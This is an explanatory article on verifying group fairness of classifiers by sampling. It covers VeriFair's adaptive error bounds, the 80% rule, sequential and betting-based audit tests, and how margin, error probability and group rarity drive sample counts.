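# Verifying Group Fairness by Sampling, and What It Costs to Check Every Sensitive Group

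## What a fairness verifier computes

Banks, employers and courts use classifiers, which are programs that take a description of a person and return one of two answers, such as hire or reject. A classifier satisfies group fairness if it gives the favourable answer to different groups of people at similar rates. A fairness verifier is a program that checks whether a classifier is fair in this sense. It takes the classifier, a description of the population the classifier will face, and a threshold for how unequal the rates may be, and it returns a verdict of fair or unfair. Some verifiers calculate the verdict exactly. Others run the classifier on a random sample of the population, so their verdict has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

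A classifier still needs to be checked when sex, race or age is hidden from it, because other features carry some of the same information. *Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020) gives the example of a small decision tree that awards health insurance using only fitness and income. In the paper's invented population, income rises with age and fitness falls. A tree that fits this population as accurately as possible accepts 72% of people under 40 and 18% of people over 40.

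### The parts of the problem

A classifier works from a list of each person's features. A feature is sensitive if somebody wants to compare how the classifier treats people who differ in it, as with sex, race or age band. College rank, income and years of experience are usually not sensitive. Whether a feature is sensitive depends on the question being asked, not on the classifier's code. The insurance tree doesn't use age, but the verifier needs it to sort people into groups.

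A compound group consists of the people who share one value on every sensitive feature. If the features are sex and age, for example, women aged 40 or over form one compound group. Ghosh and colleagues use race with three values and sex with two, which makes six compound groups. Checking each sensitive feature separately can miss large differences between compound groups. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of younger women and older men, and 40% of older women and younger men, and that the four groups are equally large. Women, men, younger people and older people then all have an acceptance rate of 60%, even though half the population is accepted at half the rate of the other half.

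The basic quantity in all of this is the positive rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable prediction:

r(g) = Pr(prediction = 1 | g)

The upright bar means "among", so the expression is the probability of a favourable prediction among members of group g. Ghosh and colleagues call this the "positive predictive value", but in medicine and most of statistics that term means the share of positive predictions that are correct.

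A fairness verifier computes probabilities over a set of people, which a population model describes. The model is a probability distribution over people's features, usually written as a short program that produces one random person each time it runs. In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) prefer a population model to a dataset because the records in a dataset may not represent the population that matters. They borrow the idea from ordinary program verification, where a proof that a program behaves well always depends on a precondition, a statement of what inputs the program may receive. The population model serves as the precondition when verifying fairness. They imagine a government agency publishing a population model, perhaps built from census data, and any organisation with a consequential algorithm having to test the algorithm against it. In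 practice, auditors more often fit a statistical model to whatever data they have, and any error in the fit carries over into the verdict.

### A job offer, worked through

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) gives a small example with all of these parts. Its classifier, which does not take sex as an input, offers a candidate a job if the candidate's college ranks 5th or better or if the candidate has more than 5 years of experience. It rejects everyone else.

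Their population model makes each candidate male or female with equal probability. College rank follows a normal distribution with the parameters 25 and 10 for everybody. Experience follows a normal distribution with the parameters 15 and 5 for men, and 10 and 5 for women. The notation leaves open whether the second number is a standard deviation or a variance, but Albarghouthi and colleagues, in an earlier version of the same example, gloss "gauss(10,5)" as mean 10 and standard deviation 5. (It is a toy. Read this way, it gives about 2% of the women a negative number of years at work.)

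The true rates then take a few lines. A college rank of 5 lies two standard deviations below the mean, so about 2.3% of candidates of either sex get an offer on that ground alone. Five years of experience is two standard deviations below the men's mean and only one below the women's, so 2.3% of men and 15.9% of women fall short of it. A candidate goes without an offer only by failing both tests, and within each sex the model draws rank and experience independently, so the two probabilities multiply:

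men: 0.977 × 0.023 ≈ 0.022 refused, positive rate ≈ 0.978

women: 0.977 × 0.159 ≈ 0.155 refused, positive rate ≈ 0.845

The women's rate divided by the men's is about 0.864. If the second parameters had been variances, the ratio would be about 0.987, and the two rates would be nearly equal.

The verdict depends on both the classifier and the population. With the same classifier code, the ratio would be exactly 1 if the women averaged 15 years of experience, as the men do, and about 0.75 if they averaged 8.

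### The measures as arithmetic

Two common measures compare positive rates directly. The statistical parity gap is the highest rate of any group minus the lowest, and the disparate impact ratio is the lowest divided by the highest:

statistical parity gap = max r(g) − min r(g)

disparate impact ratio = min r(g) / max r(g)

A perfectly even classifier has a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1. The job-offer classifier has a gap of 0.133 and a ratio of 0.864. The two measures can give different impressions. If one group's rate is 2% and another's is 1%, the gap of 0.01 looks negligible but the ratio of 0.5 looks alarming. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. Women in the example receive offers at about 86% of the rate for men, but are refused at seven times the rate.

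Neither measure asks whether the people concerned deserved the favourable answer. Equal opportunity does, by comparing only the qualified members of each group. Bastani and colleagues write it as a ratio, with a tolerance c that the user picks:

Pr(prediction = 1 | minority, qualified) / Pr(prediction = 1 | majority, qualified) ≥ 1 − c

In one experiment, the classifier recognises sketches of dogs, and "qualified" means that the sketch really is of a dog. The verifier checks whether the classifier misses dogs drawn by people outside the United States much more often than dogs drawn by Americans. A classifier that answers at random would pass, because the measure checks whether the classifier treats the groups equally, not how accurate it is.

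Equalized odds adds the unqualified. In the version that Ghosh and colleagues verify, with a tolerance ε, any two groups g and h must satisfy both of these conditions:

Pr(prediction = 1 | g, qualified) − Pr(prediction = 1 | h, qualified) ≤ ε

Pr(prediction = 1 | g, unqualified) − Pr(prediction = 1 | h, unqualified) ≤ ε

Equalized odds compares both true positive rates and false positive rates between groups. Equalized odds and equal opportunity both need a population model that includes whether each person is qualified. The job-offer model has no such feature, so neither measure is defined for it.

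What the four have in common is that each is simple arithmetic on conditional probabilities. Bastani and colleagues turn this into a small language for writing fairness requirements. Its elements are the averages of yes-or-no quantities, such as positive rates, together with constants. A user may add, negate, multiply and invert these, ask whether the result is at least zero, and join several such questions with "and", "or" and "not". The requirement that women in the example get offers at no less than 80% of the men's rate becomes

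r(women) × 1/r(men) − 0.8 ≥ 0

and a requirement about many groups becomes many such lines joined by "and". The practical benefit is that a verifier able to pin down conditional probabilities can handle any of these measures, and only the last bit of arithmetic changes. Some notions of fairness fit less easily. Individual fairness, the demand that similar people get similar outcomes, compares two runs of the classifier on two different people, and Albarghouthi and colleagues describe proofs about multiple runs as notoriously hard.

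### The 80% rule

The 0.8 threshold comes from American employment law. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC)'s *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how to assess adverse impact when an employer's selection tool uses AI.

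Computer scientists use a simplified version of the rule. Bastani and colleagues compare a minority with a majority, but the regulation compares every group with whichever group has the highest rate, as the disparate impact ratio does. These comparisons differ when the majority does not have the highest rate. The regulation also refers to "any race, sex, or ethnic group" and does not mention combinations such as Hispanic women, so researchers have extended the rule by applying it to compound groups. Four-fifths is not a strict cutoff in the regulation. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

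The rule's legal standing is now weak. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department announced that the Guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, and the federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. However, Allen and Timko, in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, count four states that have written disparate-impact liability into their own law, some of them formally adopting the Guidelines.

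For a verifier the threshold is just an input. Bastani and colleagues themselves use 0.85 in most of their experiments.

### Measuring, estimating and verifying

People use "checking fairness" to mean three different things. The simplest is measuring the rate of favourable predictions for each group in a test set and taking the ratio of those rates. The open-source toolkit AIF360 does this for whatever sample the user supplies. The result is exact for the sample but may be wrong for the wider population. Suppose an auditor draws 50 men and 50 women from the job-offer population, where the true ratio is 0.864. In about 12% of such draws, the measured ratio will fall below 0.8, and the auditor will wrongly report that the population breaches the 80% rule.

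Estimating means using a sample to infer something about the population it came from. An estimate should include both a value and a margin of error, such as a ratio of 0.86 ± 0.03 with 95% confidence.

A fairness verifier decides whether the true value for the population meets the threshold. VeriFair, built by Bastani and colleagues, guarantees that the chance of a wrong verdict is at most Δ, which the user sets in advance. FairSquare, built by Albarghouthi and colleagues, is designed to prove its answer, so any verdict it reaches is correct for the given population model.

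Verifying can be easier or harder than estimating, depending on where the threshold lies. The distance between the true value and the threshold is called the margin. If the true ratio is 0.864 and the threshold is 0.8, the margin is 0.064, and a fairly rough estimate is enough to show that the classifier passes. If the threshold is 0.85, the classifier still passes, but the margin is only 0.014 and the same estimate is too rough to show it. If the threshold is 0.9, the classifier fails. A user who wants only the verdict can stop sampling as soon as the possible error is smaller than the distance from the estimate to the threshold.

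### Two things to list

This work uses two kinds of list, which are easy to confuse because both consist of combinations of features. The first is the list of compound groups. Group enumeration computes the positive rate of each group in this list, then uses the largest and smallest rates to calculate the gap and the ratio. The job-offer example has two groups, women and men. Adding an age band, under 40 or 40 and over, would make four.

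The other list belongs to the calculation of a single group's rate. Feature enumeration goes through every combination of feature values, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and adds up their probabilities within the group. College rank and experience are continuous in the example, but the classifier depends only on which side of 5 each one falls, so four combinations cover everything:

| College rank 5 or better | More than 5 years' experience | Offer | Share of men | Share of women |
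|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.955 | 0.822 |
| no | no | no | 0.022 | 0.155 |

The three rows with an offer add up to 0.978 for men and 0.845 for women, the same rates as before. A sampling verifier skips this second list. It instead draws women at random, runs the classifier on each, and counts the offers. It still has to do this for every group on the first list.

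## Estimating a group's rate by sampling, with a stated chance of error

VeriFair, the verifier that Bastani and colleagues built, estimates each group's positive rate by repeating a short loop. For the job-offer classifier and the 80% rule, one pass goes like this:

1. Draw one woman and one man at random from the population model.
2. Run the classifier on both and record whether each gets an offer.
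3. For each sex, divide the number of offers so far by the number of people drawn so far. This is the estimated positive rate.
4. Work out how far each estimate could be from the true rate, allowing a small chance δ that the true rate lies further away.
5. Combine the two error bounds into one error bound for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's.
6. Stop and answer "fair" if even the lowest ratio within the error bound is at least 0.8. Stop and answer "unfair" if even the highest is below 0.8. Otherwise go back to step 1.

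VeriFair must be able to run the classifier but does not use its internal structure. To sample women, it draws people from the whole population and discards the men, a method called rejection sampling. When the classifier is a large neural network, VeriFair draws 1,000 people per group in each pass because networks run much faster on batches, so it may draw up to 999 more people per group than it needed.

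Most of the steps are counting. The mathematics is in steps 4 and 5.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the fixed sample size

Write r for a group's true positive rate and r̂ for the estimate from n independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the two are far apart:

Pr(|r̂ − r| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − 2e^(−2nε²)

The chance of an error larger than ε is therefore at most 2e^(−2nε²), which falls quickly as n grows. To find how many draws are enough, set this chance equal to δ and solve for n:

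2e^(−2nε²) = δ, so n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An auditor who wants the women's rate to within 0.03, with a 2.5% chance of error, needs ln(80)/0.0018 draws, or 2,435 women. This number doesn't depend on the size of the classifier, the number of features it uses, or the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every rate, so it has to allow for the worst case, a rate of one half, where outcomes vary most. For the men in the example, almost all of whom get an offer, it requires many more draws than necessary.

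Choosing ε is difficult because the right choice depends on the margin, which the auditor doesn't know beforehand. An auditor who fixes n in advance may end up with a range of possible ratios that includes 0.8. The fixed-size verifier in the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 16* (2024), part of a course on trustworthy machine learning, therefore has a third possible answer, "uncertain".

### Why repeated checking breaks the guarantee

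Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of error for a single sample size, chosen before seeing any data. That bound doesn't cover an auditor who draws 500 people, applies the inequality, and draws 500 more if the answer is uncertain. Each time the auditor checks, there is another chance of stopping on a misleading result. If each of two checks has a chance δ of misleading, the chance that at least one misleads can be as high as 2δ. With no limit on the number of checks, the sum of these chances grows without limit, so it gives no useful bound on the overall chance of error.

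In *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016) simulated 1,000 random walks with no drift, which behave like the accumulated error of an estimate. About a quarter of the walks crossed the boundary that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a 5% chance of error within 100,000 steps. Given unlimited time, every walk would cross, because the rare large excursions grow slightly faster than the boundary. The boundary and the typical size of n accumulated errors both grow like √n, while the large excursions grow like √(n ln ln n) and eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √n.

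Repeated testing also inflates false alarms in fairness audits. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) reran a standard fixed-size test after each new batch of decisions without correcting for the repetition. They set the test to allow false alarms in 1% to 10% of audits of fair models. In the few cases where the test reached a verdict sooner than their own method, its false alarm rate was above 50%.

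### The adaptive bound

If an auditor checks the estimate repeatedly as the sample grows, the error bound has to hold at every sample size at once. Zhao and colleagues point out that a weaker guarantee is not enough, because the auditor could always stop as soon as the estimate leaves the bound.

A crude way to get such a bound is to divide the allowed error probability δ among the checks, giving the nth check a chance of δ/(2n²) of being wrong. These chances add up to at most about 0.82δ, however many checks there are, so the total stays below δ. But each check has to be stricter than the last, which adds a term to the error bound that grows with ln n.

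Zhao and colleagues found a bound whose extra term grows only with the logarithm of a logarithm. VeriFair uses a version of it, which Bastani and colleagues state as their Theorem 4.1. Suppose the draws are independent and the algorithm stops, with probability 1, after some number of draws J. J may depend on the data in any way that doesn't involve looking ahead. Then

Pr(|r̂ − r| ≤ ε(δ, J)) ≥ 1 − δ

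where r̂ is the estimate after J draws and

ε(δ, n) = √( [ (3/5)·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9)·ln(24/δ) ] / n )

The first term in the square brackets allows for repeated checking as draws accumulate. It grows very slowly, from 2.34 at a hundred draws to 2.99 at a million. The second term accounts for the required confidence, as ln(2/δ) does in Hoeffding's formula. The constants come from the original result, in which a walk has at most a 12e^(−1.8b) chance of ever rising above √(0.6n·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + bn). Doubling 12 to 24 covers errors in both directions, and setting 24e^(−1.8b) equal to δ gives b = (5/9)·ln(24/δ). The 0.6 and the 1.1 are convenient choices that, according to Zhao and colleagues, hardly affect the quality of the bound.

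In their simulation, none of the 1,000 walks crossed the adaptive boundary. The boundary is somewhat more cautious than necessary, particularly for rates near 0 or 1, but when they halved it in a related test, accuracy fell below the guaranteed 95%. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) derived a bound for the same purpose that improves on those built from Hoeffding's inequality. A verifier could use their bound in step 4 without changing the other steps.

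### From two rates to a ratio

Step 5 has to turn error bounds on single rates into an error bound on the whole fairness requirement. VeriFair keeps three numbers for every quantity in the requirement: an estimate E, an error bound ε, and a chance δ that the true value lies outside E ± ε. It then applies one rule for each operation in the requirement. Given a quantity with E, ε and δ, and another with E′, ε′ and δ′, the main rules are:

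| Operation | Estimate | Error bound | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | E + E′ | ε + ε′ | δ + δ′ |
| Negative | −E | ε | δ |
| Product | E·E′ | \|E\|ε′ + \|E′\|ε + εε′ | δ + δ′ |
| Inverse, if \|E\| > ε | 1/E | ε / (\|E\|(\|E\| − ε)) | δ |

The chances add because the probability that at least one of two things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. This holds even if the two errors are related. The rule for inverses follows from a line of algebra. If X is the true value, then

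|1/E − 1/X| = |X − E| / (|E|·|X|)

The numerator is at most ε, and |X| is at least |E| − ε. The condition |E| > ε ensures that the true value is not zero, so its inverse exists.

For the 80% rule, let w be the estimated rate for women and m the estimated rate for men, both with the same error bound ε. The inverse rule gives 1/m an error of ε/(m(m − ε)). Multiplying by w with the product rule gives

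wε/(m(m − ε)) + ε/m + ε²/(m(m − ε))

Over a common denominator, the ε² terms cancel and leave

error of the ratio = ε(w + m) / (m(m − ε))

When both rates are close to 1, the error in the ratio is a little over 2ε, so the ratio is about half as precise as either rate. The error is far larger when both rates are small. If w and m are both about 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the ratio can be off by about 0.22.

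If the requirement is that some quantity is at least zero, VeriFair returns "true" when E − ε ≥ 0 and "false" when E + ε < 0. Otherwise, it draws more samples. When a requirement joins several such conditions with "and" or "or", their chances of error add up too.

VeriFair works backwards through these sums to set δ for each rate. It divides Δ, the error probability that the user chose, equally among the appearances of rates in the requirement. The 80% rule contains two rates, so each gets δ = Δ/2. An equal split isn't always best. *Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement* (Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy, 2023) keeps VeriFair's adaptive bound and extends its rules, but lets the split vary. In the paper's example, the auditor has 1,550 observations of one group and 310 of the other, Δ is 0.1, and a verdict requires the two error bounds to total no more than 0.2. An equal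 split gives 0.2004, which is slightly too high. Giving the smaller group about 2.35 times the larger group's share of Δ brings the total under 0.2. The paper's tool, AVOIR, monitors real decisions as they arrive, so its groups are often unequal in size. VeriFair has less to gain from varying the split because it draws the same number of samples from each group.

### The job offer under the 80% rule

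Take Δ = 0.05, so δ = 0.025 for each sex. The margin is 0.064, so VeriFair can stop when the error of the ratio falls to that level. Putting the true rates, 0.978 for men and 0.845 for women, into the formula gives

ε × 1.823 / (0.978 × (0.978 − ε)) ≤ 0.064

which, without rounding the inputs, requires ε to be at most 0.0325. The adaptive bound reaches 0.0325 at about 6,170 draws from each group. If the estimates stayed exactly at the true rates, the run would look like this:

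| Draws per group | Error of each rate | Error of the ratio | Possible ratios | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.248 | 0.634 | 0.23 to 1.50 | none yet |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.166 | 0.70 to 1.03 | none yet |
| 3,000 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.77 to 0.96 | none yet |
| 6,170 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.80 to 0.93 | fair |

In a real run the estimates wander around the true rates, which moves the stopping point, typically by about a thousand draws either way.

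With Hoeffding's inequality and a sample size fixed in advance, 2,070 draws per group would give the same precision. The adaptive bound needs about three times as many here because it lets the auditor keep checking the results during sampling. The crude method of dividing the error probability among the checks would need about 11,200. But an auditor could only have known to pick 2,070 by knowing the answer beforehand. An auditor who had settled on 1,000 draws per group would have ended with possible ratios from 0.77 to 0.96, which would not have been enough to reach a verdict.

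The number of draws also depends on how the user writes the requirement. As long as some men get offers, "the women's rate divided by the men's is at least 0.8" means the same as "the women's rate minus 0.8 times the men's is at least zero". The second version needs no division, and its error is 1.8ε. Under the same rules, a verdict takes about 5,370 draws per group, 13% fewer than with the first version. The first version takes more because the division rule combines the worst case from each step, and those worst cases can't all happen together.

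### What the verdict promises

Bastani and colleagues prove three properties of the VeriFair algorithm, two of which limit its chance of error. Probabilistic soundness means that if the classifier breaches the fairness requirement, VeriFair calls it fair with probability at most Δ. Probabilistic precision means that if the classifier meets the requirement, VeriFair calls it unfair with probability at most Δ. The classifier is either fair or unfair under the population model, and Δ limits how often repeated runs of the verifier, each with new random samples, would get it wrong.

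The rules for combining errors are valid, so VeriFair can give a wrong verdict only if at least one true rate lies outside its error bound when sampling stops. The adaptive bound limits that chance to δ for each rate, and the algorithm sets the δs to add up to no more than Δ, so the chance of a wrong verdict is at most Δ.

In most of their experiments, Bastani and colleagues set Δ to 10⁻¹⁰. They ran VeriFair ten times on each of 39 test problems, and every answer was correct. But 390 correct answers can't confirm an error rate of one in ten billion. The proof supports that figure, assuming independent draws and a correct program. With Δ this small, a programming mistake is more likely than an unlucky sample to cause a wrong verdict.

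The third guarantee is that VeriFair stops with probability 1, unless the requirement divides by a quantity whose true value is zero or the true value lies exactly on the threshold. Bastani and colleagues prove this with the ordinary Hoeffding inequality. They can't use the adaptive bound, since Theorem 4.1 assumes that the algorithm stops. Away from the threshold, a large enough fixed number of draws makes the estimates so accurate and the error bounds so tight that the algorithm will almost certainly have stopped by then.

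The argument fails when the true ratio is exactly on the threshold, say 0.8. VeriFair can stop only when its range of possible ratios lies wholly on one side of 0.8 (or just touches it from above). A valid range contains the true ratio, so more draws shrink the range around 0.8 without moving it off. VeriFair therefore stops only if an unlucky sample puts the estimate outside its error bound, which has a chance of at most Δ, so it runs forever with probability at least 1 − Δ. Any method that narrows in on the ratio without computing it exactly, including FairSquare, has the same problem. A user can limit the number of draws and accept "uncertain" as an answer without weakening the other two guarantees.

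### Other tests, and what each one tests

Statisticians usually describe a test by its null hypothesis, a default claim that the test rejects only when the data would be very surprising if it were true. VeriFair in effect has two null hypotheses. To answer "fair" it rejects the claim that the ratio is below 0.8, and to answer "unfair" it rejects the claim that the ratio is at least 0.8. Auditors also use tests with other null hypotheses, so the meaning of a "rejection" depends on the test.

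The standard fixed-size test in the experiments of Chugg and colleagues is a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and checks whether the observed gap between the groups is larger than the gap in nearly all of the shuffles. Its null hypothesis is that the two groups have the same rate. Few real classifiers treat two groups exactly equally, so with a large enough sample the test will reject this hypothesis for almost any classifier. If the test doesn't reject it, the classifier may be fair or the sample may be too small to detect a difference.

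Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, was an early way to stop sampling as soon as the evidence was strong enough. It compares two claims about a single rate, for instance that it is at most 0.75 (the null hypothesis) or at least 0.85. Each person who gets the favourable answer adds ln(0.85/0.75), or 0.125, to a running score, and each person who doesn't adds ln(0.15/0.25), or −0.511. To limit each kind of error to about 5%, the test stops when the score reaches 2.94 or −2.94. When the true rate is 0.85, the test needs about 90 people on average, while VeriFair would need about 2,430 to establish that the same rate is above 0.8.

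Wald's test needs far fewer people partly because its error guarantee applies only when the rate is outside the gap between 0.75 and 0.85. Inside the gap, it may give either answer. A legal threshold has no such gap, and Bastani and colleagues point out that the test requires one. If both claims use 0.8, every person adds ln(1), which is zero, so the score never changes. The test also handles only one rate at a time, while the 80% rule requires a ratio of two.

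Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, adapt Wald's idea to two groups and a single threshold. Their null hypothesis is that the statistical parity gap is no larger than a tolerance they set at 0.05. After each query, they find the pair of rates within the tolerance that best fits the data, and the best-fitting pair outside it. The score is the logarithm of how much better the second pair fits. The audit reports a violation if the score rises to 2.77 and compliance if it falls to −1.56. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the records run out, the result is inconclusive.

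Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with 20 runs for each setting. On one dataset, the main network had a gap of 0.172, far above the tolerance, and the audit detected it every time after an average of 191 queries. On another, where the gap was 0.092, the average rose to 2,349 queries and a quarter of the runs were inconclusive. In an equal opportunity audit with a gap of 0.075, 80% of the runs were inconclusive. Wrong verdicts were rare, with two in 20 runs in one setting and none in the other seven. However, they borrowed the stopping levels from Wald's simpler problem and don't claim that these levels guarantee any particular error rate. Their comparison with a fixed-size audit also needs care. In the equal opportunity audit, the fixed-size version was right every time, but it used all 3,362 eligible records, and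 the gap in those same records defined the right answer.

Chugg and colleagues do have a guarantee, which they get by treating the audit as a series of bets. A bettor who suspects that a classifier is unfair starts with a wealth of 1. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, she picks a stake λ. Her wealth is then multiplied by

1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)

where Y₀ and Y₁ are 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one. If the two groups have equal rates, this multiplier averages exactly 1 whatever the stake, so no strategy can expect a profit. A result called Ville's inequality then limits her luck. The chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At α = 0.05, she rejects the claim of equal rates when her wealth reaches 20. She can check after every bet, since the inequality covers the whole history of the game.

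Suppose she audits the job-offer classifier and always stakes λ = 1/2 on the men. Her wealth grows by half when a man gets an offer and a woman doesn't, halves when the reverse happens, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins without a loss bring her wealth above 20. On average, it takes roughly 70 pairs to reach that level. The real method takes somewhat longer because it has to estimate the stake from earlier bets.

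The betting test would correctly reject this classifier after perhaps a hundred pairs, because it tests whether men and women get offers at exactly the same rate, and they don't. VeriFair would also be correct to pass it after about 6,170, because it only requires the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's.

Chugg and colleagues also have a version with a tolerance, whose null hypothesis is that the gap is at most ε. The bettor splits her money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts ε from the difference before applying the stake. She rejects the null hypothesis if either game multiplies its starting money by 2/α. The stake must never be negative in this version, because with a negative stake she could profit from a gap well inside the tolerance. The range given in the paper omits this condition. The expected number of bets grows roughly as one over the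 square of the distance between the gap and ε, so this test also takes longer when the gap is close to ε.

In both versions, the bettor can conclude that the classifier is unfair but never that it is fair. If the classifier is fair, her wealth will probably never reach the target, and the audit continues. That suits a regulator who watches a system in use and wants to be alerted if it is unfair. An employer who needs a certificate of fairness before using a classifier needs a test that can also reject the claim that it is unfair.

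## What decides the number of samples

When VeriFair compares two groups, its running time depends on the margin, the error probability, how rare the groups are, and how long it takes to simulate and classify one person. The margin usually matters most.

### The margin

VeriFair stops when the error of the ratio has shrunk to the margin, d. Setting the error formula for the ratio equal to d and solving for ε, the error allowed in each rate, gives

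1/ε = (w + m)/(m²d) + 1/m

where w and m are again the rates for women and men. The adaptive bound makes ε² equal to B/n, where B stands for the two terms in its square brackets. The number of draws per group is therefore

n = B × [ (w + m)/(m²d) + 1/m ]²

When d is small, the 1/m hardly matters and n grows as 1/d², so halving the margin roughly quadruples the draws. For the job-offer classifier, whose true ratio is 0.8642, the formula gives:

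| Threshold | Margin | Draws per group, Δ = 0.05 | Draws per group, Δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0642 | 6,170 | 16,700 |
| 0.85 | 0.0142 | 123,000 | 329,000 |
| 0.86 | 0.0042 | 1.43 million | 3.78 million |
| 0.864 | 0.00017 | 920 million | 2.4 billion |

Moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 divides the margin by 4.5 and multiplies the draws by 20.

The number of samples also depends on the rates themselves. Suppose the employer made a tenth as many offers to each sex, so that the ratio stayed at 0.864. At a threshold of 0.80 and Δ = 0.05, VeriFair would then need about 640,000 draws per group instead of 6,170, because a given error in a small rate causes a much larger error in the ratio. Part of this increase comes from the bound, which allows for as much random variation in a rate of 0.1 as in a rate of 0.5. Owen's lecture slides on estimating rare events, *Monte Carlo* (2018),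 show that estimating a small rate to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 100 draws divided by the rate. A rate ten times smaller would therefore take ten times as many draws, not the hundred times as many that VeriFair's bound requires.

### The error probability

The user's choice of Δ affects the number of samples only through B, which includes the term (5/9)·ln(48/Δ) when the requirement has two rates. Each tenfold reduction in Δ then adds 1.28 to B. For the job-offer classifier at the 0.80 threshold, that requires about 1,200 more draws per group.

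Lowering Δ from 0.05 to 10⁻¹⁰ makes a wrong verdict 500 million times less likely but multiplies the number of draws by only 2.7. This is why Bastani and colleagues can use such a small Δ in most of their experiments. It also means that an auditor saves little time by accepting a higher risk of error.

### How much of the cost is avoidable

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower limit on the average number of observations. It applies to any sequential test that wrongly rejects its null hypothesis with probability at most α and is certain to reject it eventually when it is false. The limit is

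ln(1/α) / KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the closest distribution that fits the null hypothesis. The divergence measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, against that closest alternative.

For the job-offer classifier and the 80% rule, the closest unfair alternative has rates of about 78.6% for women and 98.3% for men. The divergence between the classifier and this alternative is 0.0117 per pair of candidates, so any test of this kind needs at least about 255 pairs on average to establish fairness at α = 0.05. At the 0.85 threshold, the minimum is about 4,700 pairs. VeriFair needs 24 times the minimum for the 80% rule and 26 times the minimum at the 0.85 threshold. Much of the excess comes from assuming the worst-case variation in each rate and from adding up the worst-case errors of the two rates.

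A better verifier could therefore use fewer samples by a large constant factor, but it would still need more as the margin shrinks. Near the threshold the divergence is proportional to the square of the margin, so the lower limit also grows as 1/d². Agrawal and colleagues also show that, for a fixed α, the number of samples must eventually grow slightly faster than this, by a factor of the logarithm of a logarithm. Some extra growth, like the slowly growing term in VeriFair's bound, is therefore unavoidable for every such test. Chugg and colleagues prove that their betting test is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible in the worst case.

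### From draws to seconds

Rejection sampling makes the draws per group more expensive. If a group makes up a share s of the population, the verifier has to generate 1/s people on average to find one member. It can discard the others without running the classifier on them, so a small share increases the number of runs of the population model but not of the classifier. The total time for two groups with shares s₁ and s₂ is about

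time = n × [ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂) × time to generate a person + 2 × time to classify a person ]

In the job-offer model each sex has a share of one half. At the 80% rule and Δ = 0.05, VeriFair generates about 24,700 people and classifies 12,300 of them. If women were 1% of candidates, it would have to generate about 620,000 people, but would still classify only 12,300. (A verifier that sorted everyone into groups, instead of searching for each group separately, would save half the work in the first case and very little in the second.)

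In some theoretical results, the sample size depends more steeply on the share. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) derives a sample size sufficient to certify parity that grows as one over the square of the smallest group's share. The square comes from treating each group's rate as an average over the whole population, with each member of the group weighted by one over the group's share. The largest possible weight then determines the error bound. A verifier that computes each group's rate from that group's members alone avoids the square.

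Bastani and colleagues ran VeriFair on 39 small test problems from FairSquare, with a threshold of 0.85 and Δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In every problem, rejection sampling kept between 20% and 21% of the people VeriFair generated, so it generated about five for each one it used. They attribute this consistency to the problems all describing the same population.

The share and Δ were nearly constant across these problems. The time per generated person ranged from about 50 to 110 microseconds, the number of people generated from 23,000 to 2.5 million, and the running time from 1.4 to 190 seconds. So most of the difference in running time came from the margins and the positive rates, and little from the size of the classifier.

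The time per person is easier to reduce. The test problems are Python programs, and Bastani and colleagues rewrote two of them in C++. For one, a decision tree with 14 nodes, the time fell from 120 seconds to 0.40 seconds. The number of draws needed does not depend on the programming language, so this kind of speedup applies at any margin.

### Rare groups

The best way to deal with a rare group is to generate its members directly. In the job-offer model, this only requires setting the candidate's sex to female before the program draws her years of experience. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proves, for a related measure, that if an auditor can choose how many samples to take from each group, the error bound no longer depends on the groups' shares. But this method doesn't work when the program calculates the group's defining feature from other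 features. Overwriting that feature leaves the others unchanged, so the simulated people no longer resemble real members of the group.

An auditor with a fixed set of records can't generate more people to test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the group size below which no disparity would be statistically conclusive. In a simple version of the calculation, a classifier refuses half of all applicants. It will refuse all four members of a group of four by chance one time in 16, or about 6% of the time, so no result from that group could show unfavourable treatment at the usual 5% level.

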